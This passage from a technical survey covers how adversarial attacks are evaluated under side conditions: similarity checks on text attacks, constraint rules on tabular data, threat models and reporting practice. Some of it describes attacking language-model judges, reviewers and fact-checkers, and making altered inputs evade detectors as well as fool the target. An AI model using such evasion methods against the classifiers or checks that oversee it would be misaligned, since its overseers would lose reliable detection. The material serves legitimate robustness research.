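Here the altered text is an adversarial example for the similarity model, not the target model. Morris calls it a second-order adversarial example. A search over many candidates tends to find such texts, because it keeps any candidate that changes the target's answer and scores above the threshold, whichever model is wrong. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang, 2022) found the usual similarity and grammar checks highly insufficient for catching invalid replacements. Some of these replacements arise because attacks that use a thesaurus ignore the different senses of a word.

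Morris proposed the constraint robustness curve to compare similarity models that score on different scales.

1. For each threshold t, attack the target by replacing words with synonyms, and accept only texts with a similarity of at least t. Record the success rate.
2. For the same t, attack the similarity model itself by replacing at least three words with antonyms. This attack succeeds if the similarity is still at least t.
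3. Plot the first success rate against the second for all values of t.

With a good similarity model, many synonym attacks pass at thresholds that still block the antonym attacks. The summary score, ACCS, is the area under the curve divided by the product of the two highest success rates. If the area is 0.105 and the highest rates are 70% and 30%, ACCS is 0.105/0.21 = 0.5.

Morris compared USE with BERTScore, which uses BERT's vectors to match individual words between two texts. USE scored higher for all nine combinations of target model and dataset. On SNLI, USE scored 0.68 to 0.73, while BERTScore scored 0.57 to 0.59. On MR with BERT as the target, the two were almost equal, at 0.383 and 0.382.

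A simpler test gave a different ranking. Morris measured how well each model separates pairs with the same meaning from pairs with different meanings. The figures are AUCs, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Pairs | USE | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 0.827 | 0.764 |
| PAWS, where pairs share most of their words | 0.608 | 0.662 |
| SNLI sentences with synonyms or antonyms swapped in | 0.635 | 0.710 |

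Morris suggests that BERTScore works better for changes of one or two words and USE for larger ones. The antonym attack had to change at least three words, which would favour USE. If this is right, an evaluator would have to choose the similarity model to suit the attack. Both models are also weak on pairs that resemble attacked texts.

The curve also depends on the assumption that synonyms preserve meaning and antonyms destroy it. In one of Morris's examples, the antonym attack changed "please those who love" to "displease those who hate", and the two reversals partly cancel.

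Synonym attacks succeeded more than twice as often as antonym attacks, and Morris infers that most published adversarial examples may be real errors by the target. The comparison can't establish this, because the two attacks use different replacements and have different goals. Morris also cites the earlier human ratings as evidence that attacks preserve meaning around 65% of the time. That figure looks like TextFooler's average rating of 3.28 divided by 5, which doesn't measure how often attacks preserve meaning.

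### A different encoder

*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov, 2022) attributes the problem to how encoders learn. Much of their training is predicting words or sentences from context, and opposites occur in similar contexts. USE gives "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity of 0.90, slightly more than the 0.89 it gives "good" and "tasty".

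Their encoder, SPE, averages the internal vectors of seven small classifiers trained on labelled data, such as reviews marked positive or negative. It gives the "good" and "bad" versions a similarity of 0.63, and the "good" and "tasty" versions 0.95.

Five raters with native or near-native English judged up to 100 successful attacks for each setting. Herel and colleagues estimated the joint success rate, with human judgment as the side condition, by multiplying the ordinary success rate by the share of texts that the raters found similar in meaning to the original. The last column uses the strict conditions of Morris and colleagues with SPE as the encoder.

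| Dataset | TextFooler with USE: ordinary | TextFooler with USE: joint | TextFooler with SPE: ordinary | TextFooler with SPE: joint | Strict conditions with SPE: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% | 20.4% | 68.3% | 30.7% | 9.1% |
| Hate speech tweets | 69.1% | 27.0% | 65.6% | 45.9% | 9.8% |
| Film reviews (MR) | 96.4% | 41.5% | 89.0% | 61.4% | 11.8% |
| Yelp reviews | 90.5% | 7.2% | 87.4% | 36.7% | 4.5% |

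SPE had the higher joint rate on every dataset, although its ordinary rate was lower. The gain was largest on Yelp, where the raters accepted only about 8 of 100 texts from the USE version. Some of this advantage may be specific to the task, since one of SPE's seven classifiers was trained on Yelp reviews. For sentiment, the similarity condition then works partly like a second classifier whose output must not change.

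The strict conditions produced cleaner texts but far fewer valid attacks. On film reviews, the looser attack with SPE fooled the classifier and satisfied the raters on an estimated 61.4% of texts, compared with 11.8% under the strict conditions. Hauser and colleagues had already objected that the thresholds of 0.90 and 0.98 reject many replacements that people accept. The success rates under 20% that Morris and colleagues measured are therefore a poor measure of how often a valid attack exists. The estimates by Herel and colleagues may be too high, because their raters judged only whether the meaning was similar and were told to ignore typos and grammar.

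### Prompts for image generators

Even attacks that change only a few characters can change what a text means, although readers can usually see through a typo. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, attacked the text encoder that the image generator Stable Diffusion uses to interpret prompts. When the attack could change up to two characters and had no other condition, it turned "bear" into "beer", "stop" into "shop" and "bananas" into "bandanas". The generator then drew what the new prompt described. An evaluator who compared the picture with the old prompt would wrongly record a failure.

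They adopted a rule from earlier work by Chanakya and others that forbids attacks from creating new English words. Their code checks whether each edit reduces the number of dictionary words in the prompt. Changing "stop" to "scop" passes, but the code rejects "bear" to "beer" because the number stays the same. The rule is only a proxy, and the code let through "grads" in place of "grass" because "grads" was not in the dictionary. Deleting the space in "a part" could also pass, since two words become one, though "apart" means nearly the opposite.

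The rule also mattered when the encoder was trained to resist attacks. Training without it reduced accuracy on ImageNet photographs, which the system labels by comparing them with short captions, from 74.7% to 65.5%. With the rule, accuracy fell only to 72.6%. Accuracy probably fell further without the rule because the encoder learned to treat "bear" and "beer" as the same word. On news topics, accuracy under attack was slightly higher without the rule, at 66.3% against 63.2%.

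### Language models as judges

Some recent studies use a language model to judge whether an altered text is valid. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, label the output of five attacks, and had ten volunteers label a smaller sample. The table gives the share of altered texts that received the original label.

| Judge | Short film reviews (about 20 words) | IMDB reviews (about 215 words) |
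|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% to 66% | 89% to 92% for four attacks, 61% for one |
| Volunteers | 63% to 70% | 87% to 91% for four attacks, 64% for one |

GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the original short reviews correctly, so the attacks changed or obscured the sentiment of many of them. Most attacks had little effect on the sentiment of long reviews, probably because the rest of the review still makes the opinion clear. The ratings from GPT-4o and the volunteers agree closely on which attack is the outlier, which supports using a language model to compare attacks. A language model is less reliable for judging a single text, because GPT-4o can itself be fooled by an altered review or recall the right label for a well-known one.

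A language model that judges similarity during the search can fail in the same way as USE. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), one language model wrote the attacks and another scored their similarity to the original. For fake news, the attacks sometimes included invented scenarios and still received high scores. Altered hate speech was often less aggressive, so a classifier that no longer flagged it may have been right.

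Human checks before the main experiment can catch attacks that change the correct label. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) had annotators check 690 claims that a language model had rewritten with 23 persuasion techniques. It kept 15 of the techniques, and 90.22% of the claims rewritten with those still had their original truth value. Nearly all the rest of these claims had become impossible to decide, and very few had switched between true and false. The 90.22% covers only the 15 techniques that were kept, so it would be too high for all 23.

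*Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), which tests detectors of AI-written text, combined BERTScore, GPT-4o ratings and three human annotators. It reports that at least 92% of 300 sampled rewrites stayed fluent and on topic. This test would be too weak for film reviews, because a review that changes from positive to negative is still on topic.

### Raters and settings

A threshold set by human ratings depends on the question raters are asked. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two texts "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. In their own study, on average only about five of the ten workers chose the most common of the five answers, so a minimum average rating of 4 hides wide disagreement.

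In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers' English proficiency affected how well they spotted altered texts, but not how well they labelled the sentiment. People with professional proficiency were best at spotting altered texts, at 64.6%, compared with 54.8% for native speakers and 57.0% for people with limited proficiency.

Text length also affects similarity scores, because replacing one word changes the vector of a long text very little. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) attacked language models that review scientific papers. A word-replacement attack changed about 14% of the text, but the BERTScore was still 0.983. TextFooler addresses this problem by comparing only a window of 15 words around each replacement.

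In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, LanguageTool found grammar errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while participants who saw both the original and altered versions said that 40.6% contained new errors. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that grammar errors don't make a text look computer-altered. But the questionnaire asked whether each text respected the rules of grammar. If the "yes" and "no" in their results are answers to that question, participants suspected 73.0% of the ungrammatical texts and 44.6% of the grammatical ones, which would suggest that grammar errors do make a text look computer-altered.

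Whether grammar and style should count depends on the attacker's situation. As Morris and colleagues note, a sentence that looks normal in a young child's homework may look suspicious in an academic paper, and readers of a pirated document, like viewers of the pirated boxing match, don't mind visible changes. The grammar check also reduced the attack's success less than any other condition in their experiments. Dropping it raised the adjusted attack's success rate by less than 2 points on every dataset.

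## Tests on data whose features must obey rules

A program can check whether the figures in a loan application are consistent, but no program can reliably tell whether two film reviews mean the same thing. In credit, phishing and network-traffic datasets, each row is a record, each column is a feature, and many features depend on one another. An attack that changes one feature without adjusting the others may produce a record of a loan or network connection that cannot exist.

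In the Lending Club dataset of past loans, the monthly payment I depends on the loan amount L, the monthly interest rate R and the number of months T:

I = L·R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1).

Suppose a classifier predicts that a borrower will not repay, and a slightly lower monthly payment would change its answer.

| | Original record | Only the payment changed | Loan amount changed too |
|---|---|---|---|
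| Loan amount | $10,000 | $10,000 | $9,032.25 |
| Monthly interest rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Term | 36 months | 36 months | 36 months |
| Monthly payment | $332.14 | $300.00 | $300.00 |
| Payment according to the formula | $332.14 | $332.14 | $300.00 |

No loan matches the middle column. The last column is a possible loan, but the smaller loan amount may also affect the classifier's answer.

Here the side-condition function g is the difference between the stated payment and the payment given by the formula. In the middle column, this difference is $32.14. Calculating g requires only the record, so the condition involves no second learned model or auxiliary output. The joint success rate is still the right measure of an attack. Some of these rules are easier to enforce than a condition on a neural network, because the attacker can recalculate the payment after each change.

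### Rules learned from data

Experts can write such rules, or a program can infer them. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, started with every possible rule of a certain form and deleted each one that a real record broke. A surviving rule in network data might be that SSH, a remote-login service, runs only over the protocol TCP. The researchers found 5,330 rules in a network-intrusion dataset with 11 features and 1,995 in a phishing dataset with 10.

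A surviving rule may still be false. When rules were inferred from the training records alone, 1.7% of the network test records and 0.45% of the phishing test records broke at least one. Some rules also described how attackers in the dataset usually probed a network, and a new attacker could do this differently.

Up to 82% of the records that PGD produced broke the rules. Sheatsley and colleagues then used a logic solver to repair them, letting it change up to a fifth of the features. This raised the model's accuracy by up to 34%, with the largest gain on the phishing data. Many repaired records no longer fooled the model, and any record the solver could not repair counted as correctly classified. On the phishing data, the solver could not repair about 40% of PGD's records.

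Their own attack changes one feature at a time, and after 10 steps at most 10% of its records broke the rules, compared with nearly 60% for PGD. The solver could repair almost all of the invalid records from their attack. The 34% gain therefore shows how poorly PGD followed by repair works on this data. Like the drop in text-attack success under strict similarity thresholds, it doesn't show how often a valid attack exists.

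### Building the rules into the search

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* gives each rule a penalty that measures how far a record is from obeying it. If a loan's term must be 36 or 60 months, a term of 40 months has a penalty of 4, the distance to the nearer permitted value. If the number of open accounts may not exceed the total number of accounts, the penalty is any excess.

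Two attacks use these penalties. C-PGD subtracts them from the loss that PGD maximises. MoEvA2 is a genetic algorithm that starts with copies of the original record, then recombines and mutates them. It keeps the versions that best fool the classifier while keeping the change small and the penalties low.

The next table shows results for two neural networks, one trained on loan data and one on traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Each figure is a share of the original records.

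| Attack | Loans: fools classifier | Loans: obeys rules | Loans: both | Botnets: fools classifier | Botnets: obeys rules | Botnets: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 22.20% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, then a solver | 0% | 2.43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| C-PGD | 22.03% | 61.68% | 9.85% | 17.57% | 0% | 0% |
| MoEvA2 | 99.90% | 100% | 97.48% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the botnet data, PGD fooled the classifier every time and the solver repaired every record, but none of the repaired records fooled the classifier. MoEvA2 found a valid attack on every record, so testing with only PGD and the solver would have wrongly suggested that the rules gave complete protection. C-PGD failed on this data, probably because the 360 rules pulled its gradient in conflicting directions.

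The framework also includes a defence that adds yes-or-no features, each calculated from two existing ones. An added feature is "yes" if exactly one of the two is at or above its average, and a new rule requires it to stay consistent with them. This defence reduced MoEvA2's success from 97.48% to 80.43% on loans and from 100% to zero on botnets. However, the new rules don't exclude any combination of the original features, and an attacker can always satisfy them by recalculating the added features after each change. The drop may therefore mostly reflect a harder search. If the added features count towards the perturbation budget, changing them also uses up some of it, although in practice the defender's own software would update them.

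### Combining gradient steps with a genetic search

Genetic search is slow, so Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy combined it with an improved gradient attack called CAPGD in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024). CAPGD halves its step size when progress stalls, carries some momentum from one step to the next, and starts from both the original record and a random point nearby. After each step, it recalculates any feature that a formula determines, such as the monthly payment. The combined attack, CAA, runs CAPGD on every record and uses genetic search only where CAPGD fails.

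They tested it on four datasets and five kinds of neural network, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The table gives robust accuracy for some of the 20 combinations. The attacks targeted only one class in each dataset, such as phishing sites or rejected loans. An invalid record counted as correctly classified.

| Dataset and network | No attack | CAPGD | Genetic search | CAA | Time, genetic search | Time, CAA |
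|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 10.9% | 18.2% | 8.9% | 75 s | 17 s |
| Loans, VIME | 67.0% | 2.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% | 49 s | 13 s |
| Intensive-care survival, TabNet | 79.7% | 10.2% | 13.9% | 5.3% | 77 s | 25 s |
| Botnets, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 157 s | 182 s |
| Botnets, TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 98 s | 110 s |

CAA matched or beat every other attack tested in 19 of the 20 combinations. The gradient attack had no effect on the botnet data, so the genetic search was essential there.

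Some of the high scores came from stopping the search too early. Another botnet network, RLN, kept 94.0% accuracy after 100 generations of the genetic search, but fell below 40% after 200 and to zero after 1,000. A larger budget also sometimes gave a worse attack. On the loan data, the network STG had 38.5% robust accuracy at a budget of 1 and 48.9% at a budget of 5, so the search at the larger budget must have missed valid attacks.

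*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) uses the same attack to benchmark more than 200 models. Among models with standard training, robustness to attacks that ignored the rules was unrelated to robustness to attacks that obeyed them. A developer who chose a model by testing it with attacks that ignore the rules could easily pick one that does badly against attacks that obey them.

*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* uses augmented Lagrange multipliers instead of a genetic search. For universal perturbations, where one change must work on many records, Nishad and colleagues raised the joint success rate on new records by 2.9 to 48 percentage points over the better of two earlier methods. The largest gain was on network-intrusion data, from 10.3% to 58.3%. The comparison was not very demanding, because one earlier method ignores rules and the other handles only linear ones.

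The smallest gain, from zero to 2.9%, was on loans, probably because of the payment formula. If an attack adds the same amounts to every loan and every payment, the results can't fit the formula for loans with different rates and terms.

When each record could have its own change, the newer method succeeded on 45.2% of loans and MoEvA2 on 19.4%. When both ran for more steps and MoEvA2 had a larger population, MoEvA2 succeeded on 69.4% and the newer method on 56.6%. With these settings, MoEvA2 took about six times as long per step, so the newer method's advantage on this dataset is speed.

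Two of the five datasets come from water plants. Their only rule was a linear relation inferred from normal sensor readings, and a reading passed if its value was no more than one standard deviation above the average. If the values are normally distributed, about 16% of genuine readings would fail, so a plant would need a looser threshold to use the rule as an alarm.

### Counting invalid records

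*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) defines the usual success rate as the share of altered records that the model gets wrong, whether or not those records are valid. Other evaluations count invalid records as failures, discard them or repair them, and this choice can change the result completely.

Suppose a model classifies 100 loan applications correctly, and an attack that ignores the rules then alters all 100 records. The model misclassifies 80 of the altered records, but only 5 of those 80 obey the rules. Of the 20 that it still classifies correctly, another 5 obey the rules. A search that follows the rules from the start finds successful attacks that obey them for 60 of the 100 applications.

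| Treatment of invalid records | Calculation | Apparent robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count them like any other | 80 of 100 succeed | 20% |
| Count them as failed attacks | 5 of 100 succeed | 95% |
| Discard them | 5 of the remaining 10 succeed | 50% |
| Repair them, after which 30 more still fool the classifier | 35 of 100 succeed | 65% |
| Search within the rules | 60 of 100 succeed | 40% |

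The true robust accuracy is at most 40%, because 60 valid attacks exist. Counting every invalid record as a successful attack can make the model look too weak, while counting them all as failed attacks makes it look far too strong. Discarding them can make the estimate too high or too low, since the few records left may be unusually easy or hard to attack. Repairing them gives valid attacks but misses those that a better search would have found.

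*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on real data. On the Lending Club loans, a gradient attack that ignored the rules produced an average of 3.7 valid records that changed the classifier's answer. Recalculating the payment after every step raised the average to 2,071.0. Preventing the attack from changing features that a borrower can't control, such as credit-bureau records, raised it further to 2,832.3.

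As with the Cityscapes attacks, the restriction behind the last increase can't have helped the best possible attacker. Both versions of the attack changed about 2,830 answers, but without the restriction about a quarter of the resulting records broke some other rule. On a dataset of online payments, the same kind of restriction cut the number of valid attacks from 93.7 to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the attacker losing access to many of the features the model relies on.

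They also scored the models after filtering out invalid records, using a measure from 0 to 1 of how well a model ranks fraudulent payments above legitimate ones. On the online payments, a neural network scored 0.433 without an attack, 0.075 under the attack that ignored the rules, and 0.433 again after filtering. But none of the altered records was valid, so filtering should have left nothing to score. Presumably the original records replaced the invalid ones, so the filtered score repeats the result on clean data.

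This may also explain why their model rankings reversed. Under a black-box attack on the same dataset, the neural network scored best of three models before filtering and worst after it. If the filtered scores mostly reflect clean records, the ranking after filtering is weak evidence about robustness.

### The CatBoost evaluation

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) tested CatBoost, a classifier made of many decision trees, on 1,000 network traffic records. The model used four features: the number of bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the state of the connection. It classified 99.3% of the records correctly before any attack.

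Their robustness score is 100 minus the average of three percentages: how often targeted attacks succeed, how often the model's answer changes, and how much of its accuracy is lost. The first two count for less if the altered records are too far from the originals, with an extra penalty for invalid categories. The accuracy loss always counts in full.

The model scored 83 against attacks that ignored the rules and 65 against attacks that followed them. The worst-case scores, which use only the most damaging result for each of the three percentages, were 73 and 13. Ignoring the rules therefore made the model look safer, even though the attacks that ignored them often fooled it. One of these attacks, HopSkipJump, changed the model's answer on 81.8% of records, partly by putting values as high as 247,739 in columns that can only contain 0 or 1. The discount reduced the 81.8% to 0.12%.

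However, the comparison is flawed because the set of attacks that followed the rules included A2PM, a method designed for tables, and the other set had no equivalent. A2PM changed the model's answer on 89.2% of records. Recalculating the scores from the published results for each attack shows how much this difference affects the comparison.

| Attacks and scoring | Average over attacks | Worst case |
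|---|---|---|
| Rules ignored, with the discount | 83 | 73 |
| Rules ignored, without the discount | 45 | 12 |
| Rules followed, including A2PM | 65 | 13 |
| Rules followed, without A2PM | 82 | 56 |

Without A2PM, the gap between the average scores almost disappears, from 83 against 65 to 83 against 82. The worst-case gap shrinks but remains, at 73 against 56. The second row shows the opposite bias. If invalid records count in full, attacks that ignore the rules make the model look much weaker on average than attacks that follow them. Silva and colleagues warn against reading the 83 as a measure of the model's robustness, and present it as an example of how an unsuitable test can mislead a user.

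The 65 is uncertain too. All the attacks except A2PM applied the rules only after the search had finished, so a search that followed them at every step might do more damage. However, the rules were looser than those for loans. They required each record to have exactly one protocol, exactly one connection state and a whole number of bytes, but did not check whether the protocol and the state were compatible. A record of a UDP connection that ended with a TCP reset would pass, although UDP has no resets. Some of the successful attacks behind the 65 may therefore also describe traffic that cannot exist.

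## Threat models and reporting practice

A joint success rate describes a real danger only if some real attacker would face the experiment's conditions. A threat model states those conditions, namely what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that most papers on defending against small perturbations used a threat model unrelated to any specific security concern. The attacker in these papers receives a random input from a dataset and may change it only within a small budget. Gilmer and colleagues had to infer these rules from well over fifty papers, because many didn't state them clearly.

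They sorted attacks by what the attacker may submit.

| The attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| a given input with changes nobody can see | none found |
| a given input with any changes that keep its content | a pirated boxing match |
| any input that doesn't look suspicious | a disguise that gets a banned person past a face recogniser and security guards |
| any input with the required content | spam that still advertises a product, or malware that still works |
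| any input at all | a mask that unlocks a stolen phone |

Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling real-world example of the first row. An attacker may prefer a subtle change, but if that fails, an obvious change or a different starting input may still work. The usual distance metrics are also poor measures of visibility. Shifting a photograph by one pixel is hard to notice, but it produces a large distance under any of them.

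The three middle rows have a side condition but no perturbation budget. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024) expresses all these categories as a test D that should output 0 for an ordinary input and 1 for an adversarial one. The attacker needs D to output 0, so setting g to D − ½ gives a side condition in the form g(x′) ≤ 0. D can represent a guard, a detector or a proxy such as the perturbation budget.

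Gilmer and colleagues also asked whether an attacker would bother with adversarial examples. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag on it. Attacks that leave other tasks unaffected need the same scrutiny. Their usual justification is stealth, which matters only if someone monitors those tasks and would react in time.

A defence trained against small changes may do little against an attacker with fewer restrictions. The strongest defence for handwritten digits at the time was the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Gilmer and colleagues let an attacker change the background without limit, but not the digit or its immediate surroundings, and the network's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, needed no knowledge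 of the network and succeeded after a median of six queries.

### The case for simple benchmarks

Carlini and colleagues accept much of this criticism but give two reasons to study worst-case attacks even if no attacker exists. The first is to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while a deliberate search might find it quickly. The second is to measure how far models are from human perception, since small changes that barely affect people can reduce an accurate model to guessing.

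A fixed distance and budget also let different laboratories compare results. Goodfellow, who helped write both papers, originally proposed small perturbations as a toy problem that would be easy to score, hoping that its solutions would carry over to harder problems. Gilmer and colleagues observe that the solutions mostly haven't. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) conclude in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that many threats don't justify the cost of robust models, but they see separate value in "lab" threat models for learning what models can do.

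The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a simple benchmark can expose a weakness, but passing it is weak evidence that a model resists attackers who follow other rules. Side conditions make results harder to compare, since each evaluator also chooses a second model and a threshold. Reporting an ordinary attack at the same budget gives others one figure they can still compare.

Whether a defence is worth using also depends on how often attacks happen, which nobody knows for most systems. A defence that loses 5 points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains 45 points under attack makes fewer errors overall only when more than 10% of inputs are attacks, since 5/(5 + 45) = 0.1. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one defended model outperformed an undefended one only if attacks happened at least 7.1% of the time. That figure is based on a 10-step attack, and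 a stronger attack could raise it by shrinking the defence's advantage.

### What real attackers do

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) compares academic research with security practice. It reviews 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences. Of these, 89% tested only neural networks and 80% used benchmarks.

Their conference slides (2023) describe a search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, that found no incident caused by adversarial examples. The slides also cover data from a security company's phishing detector. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages, which then needed manual review. The vast majority were simply unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, attackers had used tricks known for decades.

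This evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. A finished web page doesn't show how its maker chose the changes, and the slides' answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion, but it cites the same work, so it adds no independent observation.

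The economic argument is stronger. The head of AI at the security company Sophos, whom Apruzzese and colleagues quote, said that the expensive part is building a tool that produces many varied attacks without a recognisable signature, not optimising an adversarial example. This argument would weaken if such tools became cheap to build. A 2021 anti-phishing competition also showed that the number of queries is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their own expertise.

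Deployed systems impose side conditions. Facebook's spam defence has several layers that combine machine learning with other methods, and an attacker has to get past every layer. The early layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and the attacker doesn't see the result immediately. Google's phishing-page detector has two classifiers, and Miao and colleagues (2023) note that a page must evade both.

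A phishing page must also fool the person who opens it. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 470 people, who judged screenshots of genuine and phishing pages. One group saw unaltered phishing pages, while the other saw pages that had got past a detector, some made by the researchers and some by real attackers.

| Phishing pages | How often people recognised them |
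|---|---|
| Unaltered | 51% |
| Researchers' pages with a new background, a visible password or extra images | 50% to 56% |
| Researchers' pages with typos | 85% |
| Real attackers' pages | 63% |

All the researchers' pages had fooled their detector, so a test that checked only the detector would have counted every page as a success. But people recognised most of the pages with typos as phishing. The participants knew the study was about phishing, so they probably did better than they would in everyday browsing.

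The result for real attackers' pages is harder to interpret. Changes made to evade a detector might also make a page less convincing, but these pages came from a different collection and covered only eight of the study's fifteen brands, so other differences could explain the gap. Yuan and colleagues say the pages bypassed a commercial detector, whereas the slides describe pages from that detector as uncertain cases. The study also gives no joint success rate for real attackers, because it left out the pages the detector caught.

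None of these observations shows a real attacker deliberately keeping another model's output unchanged. They provide evidence for conditions that a defender or a human victim imposes, but almost none for the selective attacks on depth, age or gender predictions. Such attacks could escape notice, so their absence from an incident database is only weak evidence that nobody uses them.

Surveys of AI practitioners provide evidence about exposure to attacks, not about the attacks themselves. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* surveyed 271 practitioners about how they use AI. It concludes that all six of the most studied types of attack could apply in practice, but that researchers often assume the attacker has more information than a real one would.

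### Evaluation advice and current tools

Carlini and colleagues let the defender keep a secret, such as fresh random numbers, from an adaptive attacker only if the secret is easy to replace and impossible to extract through queries. The attack should target the whole system, including any step that rejects inputs. For systems with such a step, they recommend a curve that shows how every rejection threshold affects clean inputs, which gives more information than a single setting such as SR@5.

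They also recommend combining attacks input by input. Suppose one attack fools a model on 40 of 100 images and another fools it on a different 40. Either attack alone gives an estimated robust accuracy of 60%, but together they show that it is at most 20%. With a side condition, the evaluator must count a success only when the same altered version of an image both fools the model and meets the condition.

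Carlini and colleagues warn against following their checklist mechanically, since a useless defence could pass every item.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) put two of these recommendations into practice in *Adversarial Frontiers*. They run several attacks that each look for the smallest successful change, keep the smallest one found for each input, and plot robust accuracy against every budget. Testing at a single budget can mislead, because 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking as the ℓ2 budget varied.

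With 12,000 queries per input, their attacks estimated the whole curve at least as well as AutoAttack on 35 of 39 pairings of an unseen model with a distance. At AutoAttack's usual budgets, the advantage was smaller, and for ℓ∞ AutoAttack was slightly stronger on average. All the new attacks use gradients, so they may make a defence that hides its gradients look more robust than it is.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) combines a review of nine sources with a testing tool that offers more than 50 attacks. The tool checks for hidden gradients before running attacks that need a lot of computation, and it reports the worst result across several kinds of change. For leading CIFAR-10 models, average and worst-case robustness differed by 23.5 percentage points. Talluri notes that the reviewed work contains no field studies of attacks on production systems and no studies of how practitioners interpret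 robustness reports.

Standard tools still can't handle conditions on auxiliary outputs. AutoAttack and the attacks of Scionis and colleagues search only for a wrong answer, and the main features Talluri lists include no requirement on a second output. Among research tools, CGDTest accepts logical conditions on a network's outputs, and the combined attack in TabularBench enforces constraints on input features. But no common benchmark specifies a second model, a threshold and a strong joint search.

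The method of Scionis and colleagues could be extended to side conditions fairly easily, because it needs only a distance for each input. An evaluator could plot one curve for r, the smallest change that fools the target, and another for s, the smallest change that also meets the side condition. If r is within a budget of 4/255 for 70% of inputs and s for only 30%, the condition blocks attacks on 40% of inputs at that budget. But both distances come from imperfect searches, so part of the gap could be due to a weaker joint search.

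### What a claim must state

A reader needs six pieces of information to interpret an attack with a side condition.

- **Who imposes the condition.** A low joint success rate is evidence of security only if the system enforces the condition.
- **The threshold.** For a detector, this includes the share of clean inputs it wrongly rejects. For a similarity score, it includes evidence from human ratings that the threshold preserves what matters. "Depth estimation stays accurate" is too vague, while "the depth error on each image rises by no more than 1%" is a condition that others can check.
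- **Whether the condition applies to each input or only on average.**
- **The budget.** The claim should name the distance and the largest change allowed, or give a curve over many budgets. If there is no budget, it should say what else limits the attacker.
- **The attacker's knowledge of each model.** Fenaux and Kerschbaum divide knowledge into information about the model, its data, its training and its defence. An attacker may know the target completely and the detector only through queries, so a single label such as "white-box" may not be enough. The claim should also say whether the defender could train on examples of the attack first, which makes detection much easier.
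- **The joint success rate.** The claim should say which inputs it covers and how it treats invalid ones, a choice that changed the CatBoost scores considerably.

The last item is easy to get wrong. Suppose an ordinary attack alters 1,000 inputs, and 900 of the altered versions fool the target while 300 escape the detector. The number that do both could be anywhere between the two extremes below.

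| Altered inputs that | Smallest overlap | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| fool the target and escape the detector | 200 | 300 |
| only fool the target | 700 | 600 |
| only escape the detector | 100 | 0 |
| do neither | 0 | 100 |

If an attack on 1,000 inputs produces 900 versions that fool the target and 300 that escape the detector, between 200 and 300 do both. The minimum is 200 because 900 + 300 is 200 more than the number of inputs, and the maximum is 300 because only 300 escape the detector. Multiplying 90% by 30% gives 27%, or 270 inputs, but this is correct only if fooling the target and escaping the detector are statistically independent. If the evaluator ran the detector only on the 900 versions that fooled the target and 300 of those escaped, exactly 300 do both. The evaluator must therefore state which inputs each figure covers.

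Suppose the evaluator checks 1,000 altered inputs from an ordinary attack and finds that 240 both fool the model and evade the detector. The joint success rate for these outputs is 24%, but this may greatly understate what an attacker can do, because the attack was not optimized to evade the detector and returned only one version of each input.

Two versions of one discarded input, both within the budget, might look like this. The target model misclassifies a version when its margin is negative, and the detector flags any version with a suspicion score above 0.5.

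| Version | Target's margin | Suspicion score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | −5 | 0.9 | fools the target, but the detector flags it |
| Q | −0.1 | 0.3 | succeeds at both |

An ordinary attack selects P over Q because P makes the target more wrong. Filtering then removes P, and the evaluator never sees Q. Checking every intermediate version would find Q if the search happened to pass through it, but only a search for both goals is designed to find it.

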